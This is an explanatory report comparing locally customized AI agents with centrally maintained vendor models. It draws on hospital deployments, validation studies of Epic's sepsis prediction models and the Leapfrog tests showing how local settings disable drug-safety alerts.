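# Safety of locally customized AI agents compared with centrally maintained vendor models

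## What can be changed locally, and who maintains it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to produce text and to take actions through tools, such as placing an order or changing a setting. A vendor builds the model or the finished product and supplies it to many sites. A deployer, such as a hospital or an industrial plant, uses it. Under central maintenance, the vendor tests, monitors and updates one version for all its customers. Local customization is any change a deployer makes to how the system behaves at its own site, from adding a sentence of instructions to retraining the model.

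The effect of such a change on safety depends partly on which component the deployer alters, because different people test and repair different components.

### The parts of a deployed agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents that people run on their own machines and traces how these agents handle a request. Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text. The software around the model, called the runtime, combines the agent's instructions, its stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent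 reaches its step limit.

The table lists the parts from the inside out, with the people who usually control each one.

| Part | Who can change it | Who tests the change | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor; also a deployer that fine-tunes the model or holds a copy | Whoever did the training | Whoever keeps the earlier version |
| Trained refusals | The same people, through training | The vendor for the model as supplied; the deployer after retraining | Whoever can restore the earlier weights |
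| Vendor filters | The vendor; the deployer within the vendor's limits | The vendor for the defaults; the deployer for its own settings | Either |
| Standing instructions | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |
| Stored memory | The agent during use; the deployer | The deployer, usually after the fact | The deployer, once someone finds the faulty entry |
| Add-on skills | Their authors; the deployer by installing them | The deployer, before installation | The deployer, by removing them |
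| Tools and permissions | The deployer; the vendor in a closed product | Whoever grants the access | Whoever grants the access |
| Alert thresholds | The deployer, or a team that oversees several sites | The deployer | The deployer or the central team |

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. The model refuses certain requests because training set these same weights to make refusal likely, and no separate switch controls it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the intended behavior of the company's models, including those behind ChatGPT, into hard rules and defaults. Users and the developers who build on a model can override the defaults, which cover matters such as tone and format, but not the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with serious harm. This is the behavior OpenAI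 aims for, and the company concedes that no training process covers every situation and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights again and can weaken refusals.

Vendor filters are separate programs that check text entering and leaving the model. Microsoft applies them by default to the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. The default threshold is medium severity for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Above that threshold, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. Microsoft trained and tested these text filters on eight languages, and tells customers to do their own testing in every case. Customers can adjust the filters, but only those Microsoft has approved can turn them off. In Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant,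 users can switch off harmful-content protection within a conversation if their organization's administrator has enabled that option. None of the default categories covers a wrong drug dose or an unsafe machine setting, so a site needs other safeguards against its own hazards.

The deployer's standing instructions are text that the runtime places before each request. Pirch and colleagues stress that this text guides the model but doesn't enforce anything, and that later material in the conversation can override it. An instruction never to place an order without approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than a runtime that withholds the ordering tool until someone approves.

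Memory and skills add more text. The agents in the survey keep memory in files that separate lasting lessons from daily notes, and they shorten these files when space runs out. A tool error left in a shortened file can influence the agent's later behavior. A skill is a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, and it may include its own programs. Online marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026.

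Tools are programs with defined inputs, such as one that sends an email or writes a file. Permissions limit what those tools can reach. IronClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, restricts certain tools to a list of approved web addresses and enforces the limit in code, whatever the model produces. Alert thresholds set the level at which a system warns a person. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms, and the right balance can differ between hospitals that use the same product.

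### Four common arrangements

A hospital that uses a vendor's agent as supplied changes none of these parts. Epic is the largest seller of electronic health records (EHRs), the main software hospitals use for patient records and orders. Its assistant, Art, summarizes a patient's record before a visit. More than 300 healthcare organizations use the summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). If the summaries go wrong, the hospital can report the fault or stop using the feature, but Epic has to fix the fault.

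Epic also sells vendor agents that the deployer configures. With its Agent Factory platform, a hospital can use any of 120 AI features unchanged, adapt one, or build an agent without writing code. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, gave the example of adding a visitor guide to the patient assistant Emmie so that it can direct people to parking. ECU Health built its own agent to summarize requests to its transfer center. Early adopters have the platform now, and Epic plans wide availability in 2027. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI (2026) launched in January, similarly lets a hospital connect its approved policies, share templates among staff, decide which roles have access and keep audit logs. Although the vendor can test such a product, only the hospital knows whether the policies it connected are still in force.

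In a third arrangement, the vendor hosts a model that the deployer has fine-tuned on its own data. Microsoft screens the training data for harmful content, stops the training job if the content exceeds a set severity, and evaluates the finished model for harmful responses before the deployer can use it. A screen for harmful content would not catch an outdated dosing rule in the training examples, so the deployer has to look for it.

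The host also decides how long the tuned model lasts. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but its own list shows notice for GPT-4o on October 14, 2026 and shutdown three months later, on January 14, 2027. Microsoft listed a retirement date of March 31, 2027 for an August 2024 version of the same model on its own service. After January 6, 2027, OpenAI's remaining self-serve customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs, although their existing tuned models keep running until the base model retires. A hospital that finds a fault in such a model after that date can change the model's instructions or stop using it, but cannot retrain it through OpenAI.

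The deployer takes on the most responsibility when it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026) describes such a platform at University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany. The hospital's Data Integration Center built it around Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with about 90 billion weights, on a server with a single graphics processor, and opened it to staff in March 2025. Of 91 staff who completed a survey two months later, 34 criticized the quality of the answers, and 12 of those criticisms concerned false output such as invented references. No outside company can withdraw or repair the hospital's copy of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections to its own open-weight models or revoke access to them after release, and that businesses may have to rebuild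 the safeguards that come with its hosted products.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR is a custom platform built around models from several vendors. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital writes the prompts, selects the patient data and matches a model to each task. ChatEHR mostly summarizes records and flags cases for staff to act on, so it has less autonomy than a full agent. It had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

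Seven of its functions apply fixed prompts to defined groups of records. For each new function, the Stanford team builds a test from real cases with answers that clinicians have checked, and reruns it whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model. Staff also periodically re-extract some records to detect failures in data retrieval and changes in how clinicians document care. One function screens for infections after surgery. The hospital designed it to miss as few infections as possible and aimed for trained reviewers to confirm 10% of flagged cases. A hospital with fewer reviewers might choose a different threshold.

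Such work is expensive to maintain. Boston Children's Hospital built its own chatbot, Internal GPT, and is now adopting ChatGPT for Healthcare while keeping the older tool running. Sarah Lindenauer, who directs innovation strategy there, told the journalist Alyx Arnett that partnering would probably make more sense in the long term, given the resources required and the pace of innovation. In the same article, the radiologist Felix Busch says a hospital should ask whether it can keep the model version fixed, whether the vendor announces changes, and whether the hospital can test updates or roll them back. If the answer to all of these is no, the hospital depends on the vendor to notice faults at its site.

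### Configuration and deeper customization

Hospitals faced these choices long before they had language models. For *Finding the ‘sweet spot’ between customisation and workflows when optimising ePrescribing systems*, Heeney, Malden and Sheikh (2022) interviewed 54 clinicians, pharmacists and informatics staff at eight hospitals and one health system in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway. Clinicians use ePrescribing systems to order drugs. These systems often include clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice or warnings, such as an alert about a dangerous order.

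Heeney and colleagues distinguish configuration, which uses options the system or its vendor already provides, from customization, which changes the underlying code. Local customization in the broad sense includes both. For an AI agent, connecting a policy document or changing a filter setting is configuration. Adding new code or retraining the model changes the system more deeply, even when the vendor hosts the training.

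The interviewees had good reasons to change their systems. At a Dutch hospital, the software did not recognize the barcodes on some antibiotics, so nurses on several wards worked around the scanning step, which is meant to catch errors. The hospital's medication committee eventually traced the problem to the barcodes. If the hospital had left the vendor's product alone, staff would still have been unable to use this safety check.

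But sites that modified their systems heavily could miss vendor updates and had to train their own staff on functions that existed nowhere else. Heeney and colleagues also cite earlier research that found confusion over who should maintain a modified system. One American hospital, whose vendor had encouraged local design, gave every clinical trial its own set of orders and ended up with 4,500 order plans, which its chief medical information officer called "impossible to maintain". That burden came from the number of separate local versions, so an organization could repeat it with thousands of agent instructions without changing any code or model weights.

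Some sites combined local changes with central oversight. One health provider's central team monitored changes to alerts at its hospitals and reversed some of them to keep safety functions uniform. The provider also reviewed data on local rule changes to find those worth keeping. Most of the sites had become more cautious about modification over time. The study drew on staff accounts from digitally advanced hospitals, most of which used Epic or its competitor Cerner. It is good evidence of how maintenance breaks down, but weaker evidence of how often this harms patients, which it did not measure.

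### Three outcomes to keep apart

The question of whether a customized agent is safer combines three outcomes that can move in different directions.

Fit to the site means how well the agent suits local patients, equipment, data and working practices. The problem with the Dutch barcodes was poor fit, which weakened a safeguard that nobody had switched off.

Preservation of safeguards means that an agent's refusals, filters, alerts and blocks still work after a change. An agent can become more accurate on a hospital's own cases while losing some of these safeguards, and a test of accuracy alone would not detect the loss.

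People can notice and correct faults only if someone knows what changed and they have cases to test it on and a way to undo it. Central maintenance does not guarantee these conditions, since a vendor may never see the local error. They are also possible under local control. Staff at Stanford, for example, can use test cases to check each fixed task when a vendor changes a model. Each of the 4,500 order plans, however, may have suited its trial, but the hospital could no longer maintain them all.

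### Limits of the comparison with older software

Few studies directly compare customized and vendor-run agents, so older systems are a valuable source of evidence. Hospitals and industrial plants have spent decades adapting vendor products whose failures can injure people. As with AI agents, the vendor knows the product, while staff at the site know the local conditions. Plants have also developed management of change, the rule that people review, approve, test and record a change before it takes effect.

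Nobody can tell from an AI agent's settings how it will behave. In conventional prescribing software, by contrast, a dose alert fires when an order exceeds a limit that a pharmacist can find in the configuration. Heeney and colleagues found that even with prescribing systems, staff had to learn that the software might not be doing everything people thought it did. The gap between what people expect and what the software does is wider with agents because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding text, the model and the task. Reviewers can learn what the deployer intended by reading the instructions, but to learn what the agent does, someone has to run it on many cases, and run it again when the model changes, even if the instructions stay the same.

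The other difference is that an agent's actions are open-ended. A prescribing system offers a fixed set of functions, while an agent can combine its tools in unplanned sequences, and some agents can install new skills or modify their own code. Open-ended use makes even a system that mostly writes text hard to test in advance. Shah and colleagues sorted the questions that clinicians typed into ChatEHR's chat window during its first three months and found 849 clusters of medical tasks. Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks matched the catalog behind MedHELM, the set of medical tests that had informed the hospital's choice of models. The team therefore samples real conversations. In 719 summaries, it found an average of 0.73 statements per summary that had no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted the record. Evidence from older software therefore applies best to keeping change records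 and to the parts of an agent that ordinary code enforces, such as permissions and alert thresholds. It is a weaker guide to the effects of new instructions or retraining.

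## How local tailoring can improve accuracy at a site

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic supplies hospitals with a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. The first version of the model was the same everywhere, but hospitals can retrain the second on their own records. Researchers have tested both at a range of sites.

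The model only produces scores, so it is not an AI agent. But a hospital that lets an agent page a doctor or order a test also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the agent acts.

### Measuring accuracy

At a given alert threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, so a nurse can use it to judge how likely an alert is to be right.

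Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare models without fixing a threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

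AUROC takes no account of how rare the condition is, so a model can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. PPV does depend on the prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of the Epic model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83 at the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the hospital stays in the analysis involved sepsis. Out of 10,000 such stays, the model would flag 246 of the 410 with sepsis and 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. Its PPV would therefore be 246 divided by 1,876, or about 13%, with between six and seven false alarms for each sepsis case flagged.

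If sepsis were twice as common and nothing else changed, PPV would be about 24%. This effect of prevalence explains why MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had a lower PPV than Oregon Health & Science University (20% against 26%) despite better specificity (96% against 88%). Only 1.8% of stays at MetroHealth involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% at the Oregon hospital.

### Why one model performs differently across sites

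Some hospitals have patients who are harder to classify. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the Epic model at nine hospitals in one network, and Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital. AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. A high rate of sepsis raises PPV arithmetically, but it may also come with patients whom the model ranks less well.

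Accuracy also varies between departments. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States. For sepsis within the next eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* offers one reason, from a different hospital. There, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. These percentages are a rough guide, because significance depends on the number of cases as well as the strength of the link. Still, a measurement that helps identify sepsis in one department may not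 do so in another.

A site's working and recording habits affect accuracy because a model can use only what is in the record at the time. The second version of the Epic model does not give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues found that in 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan, the patient met the definition of sepsis within that hour but had no blood count yet. Retraining cannot supply a missing test result, though a hospital might be able to run the test sooner.

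Staff may record the same fact in different places. Before Mass General Brigham could use the model, its team had to match each of the vendor's inputs to a local equivalent. The team also decided that a blank entry for oxygen delivery meant the patient was breathing room air. If a hospital leaves such entries blank for other reasons, the same rule would give the model wrong information.

The mix of patients can also change at a single site. Alerts from the Epic model rose sharply at 24 US hospitals after the COVID-19 pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts one month may produce too many the next.

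### Version 1: fixed coefficients

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The coefficients were the same at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a much lower AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, across 38,455 hospitalizations, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%), and about seven out of eight flagged patients did not have sepsis (PPV 12%).

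Part of this gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes alone were "imprecise". Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital may get a worse result than the vendor because its patients are different or because it defines the condition differently.

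Another problem was that Version 1 used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. In a second study at Michigan, which Dutta and colleagues also describe, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUROC of 0.62. Counting only the predictions made before treatment began, when a warning would have been most useful, lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

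Patel and colleagues combined the two Michigan studies with the results from the nine hospitals. The mean AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval was below Epic's range. Differences between sites, rather than chance, accounted for nearly all the variation in results, so a hospital could not have used the mean to predict how the model would perform on its own patients. Nine of the 11 results came from a single hospital network.

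A vendor's figure can be accurate on average but misleading for a particular site. Patel and colleagues calculated a mean AUROC of 0.79 for another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. That mean was close to the 0.80 they derived from Epic's own results, but values for individual studies and hospitals ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Patel and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test such models on their own patients and consider retraining them. Their sepsis results strongly support local testing but provide less evidence about retraining, because all three sepsis studies used the fixed version.

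### Version 2: training at each site

The second version, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Epic sets the design and the inputs, and a hospital can adjust the model's parameters using its own past records. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for this adjustment. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

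Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned version 2 before turning it on. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. At each site, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Specificity | PPV |
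|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on these patients. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold.

The required score ranged from 14 to 37. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory, but with extra false alerts at Emory. A hospital can correct this by checking scores against its own cases and moving the threshold, so some of the benefit of local tailoring is available through configuration alone, without changing the model's parameters.

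Even with training at each site, version 2's performance varied, and it was weakest at Michigan and Oregon, two referral centers whose patients had longer stays and more often developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department. False alerts also remained a problem. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make them more accurate. The study did not examine whether version 2 reduced deaths.

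The model may also have influenced its own test. Clinicians saw version 2's alerts, which may have led some of them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so this would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so the effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this risk by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition, which is common in clinical research. They tested it on 198,494 encounters from the following year, using Sepsis-3 and two other definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 comes from the federal program for hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition comes from public health surveillance.

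The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, at 0.94, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. But PPV was higher for Sepsis-3 (11.4%) than for SEP-1 (6.8%) or the Adult Sepsis Event (5.9%). Only 1.2% of encounters met the SEP-1 definition, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3. A hospital should therefore test a model against the definition its staff will act on, and look at PPV as well as AUROC.

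The best threshold also depended on the group of patients. For all encounters under Sepsis-3, a score of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82.4% of cases but flagged about one encounter in five. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, which would still have flagged more than a third of them.

One set of parameters still worked about equally well across very different hospitals. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centers, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the small critical access hospitals. Mass General Brigham did its local training once for the whole system, so a central team could maintain one model instead of nine.

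### Whether local training caused the improvement

Version 2 added local training, but Epic also replaced the algorithm, revised the predictors and trained the new model on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which favored version 2. They state that they cannot comment on how the model would have performed without fine-tuning, because every site had fine-tuned it.

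Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, again without showing clinicians the scores. With one score per hospitalization, AUROC was 0.86, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found for tuned models. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6% and PPV was 14.5%.

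This result suggests that much of the improvement came from Epic's redesign, which any hospital could have received as an ordinary vendor update. It isn't conclusive, because the Tufts hospitals had different patients and the researchers used a simpler measure of organ failure to identify sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues' other analysis, which scored each prediction separately, seems to point the opposite way. AUROC dropped to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The equivalent AUROC for the tuned model at Mass General Brigham was 0.84, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Tufts team calculated accuracy for each hour after admission and then averaged the hours. Tuttle and colleagues expect that local training would improve the model at Tufts, though they did not try it. The clearest test would be to run the tuned and untuned versions on the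 same patients.

### Sepsis Watch: a model that worked elsewhere

Duke University's Sepsis Watch shows that a sepsis model does not always need retraining when it moves to a new site. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in the order they arrive. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describes training on Duke data only and mentions no retraining in Ohio. The test data came from a different state, type of hospital and period than the training data, and the test period included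 the pandemic.

The study by Valan and colleagues shows that a model can be highly accurate at a new site without local training, but these figures do not show that Sepsis Watch is better than the Epic model. The study looked only at the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where the Epic model also did best at Mass General Brigham. It used a different definition of sepsis and tested the model on past records, not in live use. Several of the researchers also worked at Duke.

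Sepsis Watch still needed local settings. The emergency department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, also had the least sepsis, at about 1% of visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each site, that department had the lowest PPV, 16.3%, compared with 23.9% at the largest department. There, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught nearly every case but produced 147 alerts a day, while a threshold of 0.6 would have caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial with front-line staff, who know how many alerts they can handle.

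The preprint also describes a more direct test of local training, in which Moor and colleagues (2023) developed sepsis models on data from several hospitals. AUROC averaged 0.84 at the hospitals that supplied the training data but 0.76 at hospitals that had not. Fine-tuning the models on a small amount of data from the new hospital improved results there, but not to the original level. This is better evidence for local training than the comparison between Epic's two versions, because the type of model stayed the same. It suggests that retraining can recover part of the accuracy a model loses at a new hospital. Retraining has less to recover where a model loses little accuracy, as with Sepsis Watch in Ohio, and Valan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes additional expertise, staff and computing.

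### What carries over to language-model agents

None of these studies tests whether a language-model agent makes fewer mistakes at a site once it has that site's rules, documents or test cases. The most direct test would be to run the same agent on the same local cases, with and without the local material, and have staff count the errors. The published error rates for Stanford's ChatEHR cannot show how many errors its local prompts prevented, because they cover only the system with those prompts.

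There is a good argument that local documents should improve an agent's accuracy. The sepsis models had to learn statistical patterns from tens of thousands of past cases, but much of what an agent needs to know about a site is plain fact, such as which antibiotics the hospital stocks or who approves a transfer. A vendor can't train a general model on facts it has never seen, so without local documents the agent has to guess or ask. If the agent gets one of these facts wrong, a current document could correct the error, while improving the general model would not.

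An agent given the right document may still use it incorrectly. ChatEHR's summaries sometimes contradicted the records they were based on. A deployer that connects its drug policy to an agent therefore needs to check the agent's answers against the policy on real cases.

When fewer patients need an intervention, a larger share of an agent's alerts will be false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an agent pages a specialist for 90% of the patients who need one and 5% of those who don't. At a site where 5% of patients need a specialist, about half of the pages will be justified. At a site where only 1% do, about 15% will be. If the agent can also order tests or start treatment, a false alarm becomes an unnecessary intervention unless someone stops it. A site with few true cases may therefore need a stricter threshold or human approval before the agent acts, even if the vendor's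 default works well elsewhere.

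## How local settings switch off vendor safety checks

Hospitals face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers with drug-safety software, which lets them turn off single warnings or whole groups. More than 2,000 US hospitals have measured the remaining protection by entering dangerous orders for fictitious patients and counting how many their systems caught. Few other tests measure so directly how a site's settings affect a vendor's safeguards.

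### How a drug-safety check works

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks it against a set of rules and shows an alert if the order breaks one. One rule might be that a patient with asthma should not receive propranolol, a heart drug that can make asthma worse. Most hospitals get these rules from a medication knowledge base, a commercial database that usually comes from a different company than the electronic health record (EHR). One such database, Medi-Span from Wolters Kluwer, checks for drug interactions, allergies, unsafe doses, duplicate treatments, wrong routes (such as an injection into the spine instead of a vein), and conflicts with the patient's diagnosis, age or pregnancy.

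The hospital then decides which rules raise an alert. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the choices that Medi-Span offers. A hospital can set a minimum severity for interaction alerts, so that moderate interactions no longer interrupt anyone. It can decide how far a dose must exceed the recommended limit before the doctor sees a warning, and it can exclude some classes of drugs from the duplicate check. It can also limit allergy warnings to the exact drug in the patient's record or extend them to related drugs.

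These configuration choices can remove a safeguard completely. When no alert appears, the doctor can't tell whether the order passed the check or the check was off. The federal program that certified EHRs did not catch such gaps, because it tested vendors' products before installation and had no practical way to test every hospital's settings.

### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers, rates hospitals on safety. Since 2008 its annual survey has included a test of computerized physician order entry (CPOE), the part of the EHR in which doctors order drugs. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed the test.

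Under the procedure in the Leapfrog Group's *Prepare for CPOE Tool*, the hospital downloads a list of fictitious patients, usually 10 to 14, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. Staff have three hours to enter them into the live system or an exact copy of it. They then download the test orders, which starts a second three-hour limit. Someone who routinely prescribes at the hospital enters and signs each order, writes down any warning that appears, and cancels the order before starting the next. Messages that go only to a pharmacist don't count. The hospital submits its answers online and gets a score immediately.

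Most of the orders are dangerous. Examples in the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) include a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin and a prescription of diazepam, a sedative, for a patient over 65. Almost all the scenarios come from real cases in which patients suffered injuries or died, according to Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. The hospital gets credit if the system warns the prescriber or blocks the order:

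Score = dangerous orders that trigger a correct warning or block / dangerous orders for drugs the hospital can prescribe electronically

If a hospital does not stock four of 40 test drugs and its system catches 27 of the other 36 orders, it scores 75%. To meet Leapfrog's standard, a hospital must score at least 60%, and its prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer.

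A hospital could otherwise get a perfect score by setting its system to warn about everything, so the test includes harmless control orders that should produce no warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on these orders, which happens to fewer than 1% each year, according to Classen and colleagues. The test also includes "nuisance" orders, drug combinations that doctors once thought risky but that have proved safe. *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records* (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019) explains that the hospital learns which nuisance orders set off an alert, but that these alerts did not affect its overall score. The test therefore penalized missed dangers much more heavily than unnecessary warnings.

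### One product at 358 hospitals

Co and colleagues used the test to compare Medi-Span as the vendor supplies it with Medi-Span as hospitals run it. They took a version of the test that a randomly chosen hospital had completed in 2018 and ran it on the product in a test setup, with every possible alert turned on and no EHR. They also collected the results of all 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span and took the test between 2017 and 2019. They left out checks on laboratory results and drug monitoring because the vendor could not run them in its setup.

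The fully enabled product scored 94%. The hospitals averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019.

| Type of check | Medi-Span with all alerts on | Average hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
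| Route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| All checks | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

The last row counts potentially fatal orders from the other categories. On average, nearly one in five of these went through without a warning at hospitals whose software could have caught them. The share caught in each hospital's test ranged from none to all, even though one might expect a hospital that was cutting down on alerts to keep the ones for fatal orders.

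Hospitals did worst on the checks that depend on who the patient is. The age check covers drugs that older people should generally avoid, and hospitals caught only 22% of those orders. Some hospitals may have judged that they had so many older patients that the warnings would be constant, although the study did not ask for their reasons. A low score does not always mean that someone turned a check off. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals find it hard to keep pregnancy status accurate in the record, so an alert about a drug that harms a fetus may be on but lack the data to trigger it. Alerts can also stop by accident, for example after a software update.

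The hospitals clearly outperformed the product on the route check, partly because Medi-Span's rules left out some unlikely scenarios, which the vendor is now adding. Many hospitals also had a better safeguard than an alert. For vincristine, some removed the spinal route from the ordering menu so that nobody could select it by mistake. Doctors inject this cancer drug into a vein, and it can kill a patient who receives it in the spinal fluid. This local change made the system safer than the vendor's version without adding alerts. At least one hospital scored 100% overall in 2018, higher than the product.

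The comparison has several weaknesses. Medi-Span was tested on one version of the test, while each hospital received a slightly different one. The product's 50% on route checks may be based on as few as two orders. Because the product ran without an EHR, its score does not reflect missing diagnoses or faulty connections, which lower a hospital's score regardless of its settings. Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in showing that the product works and that the gaps arise elsewhere. But the 28-point gap is too large for differences between test versions to explain easily, and scores at hospitals with the same product ranged from 24.2% to 100% in 2018.

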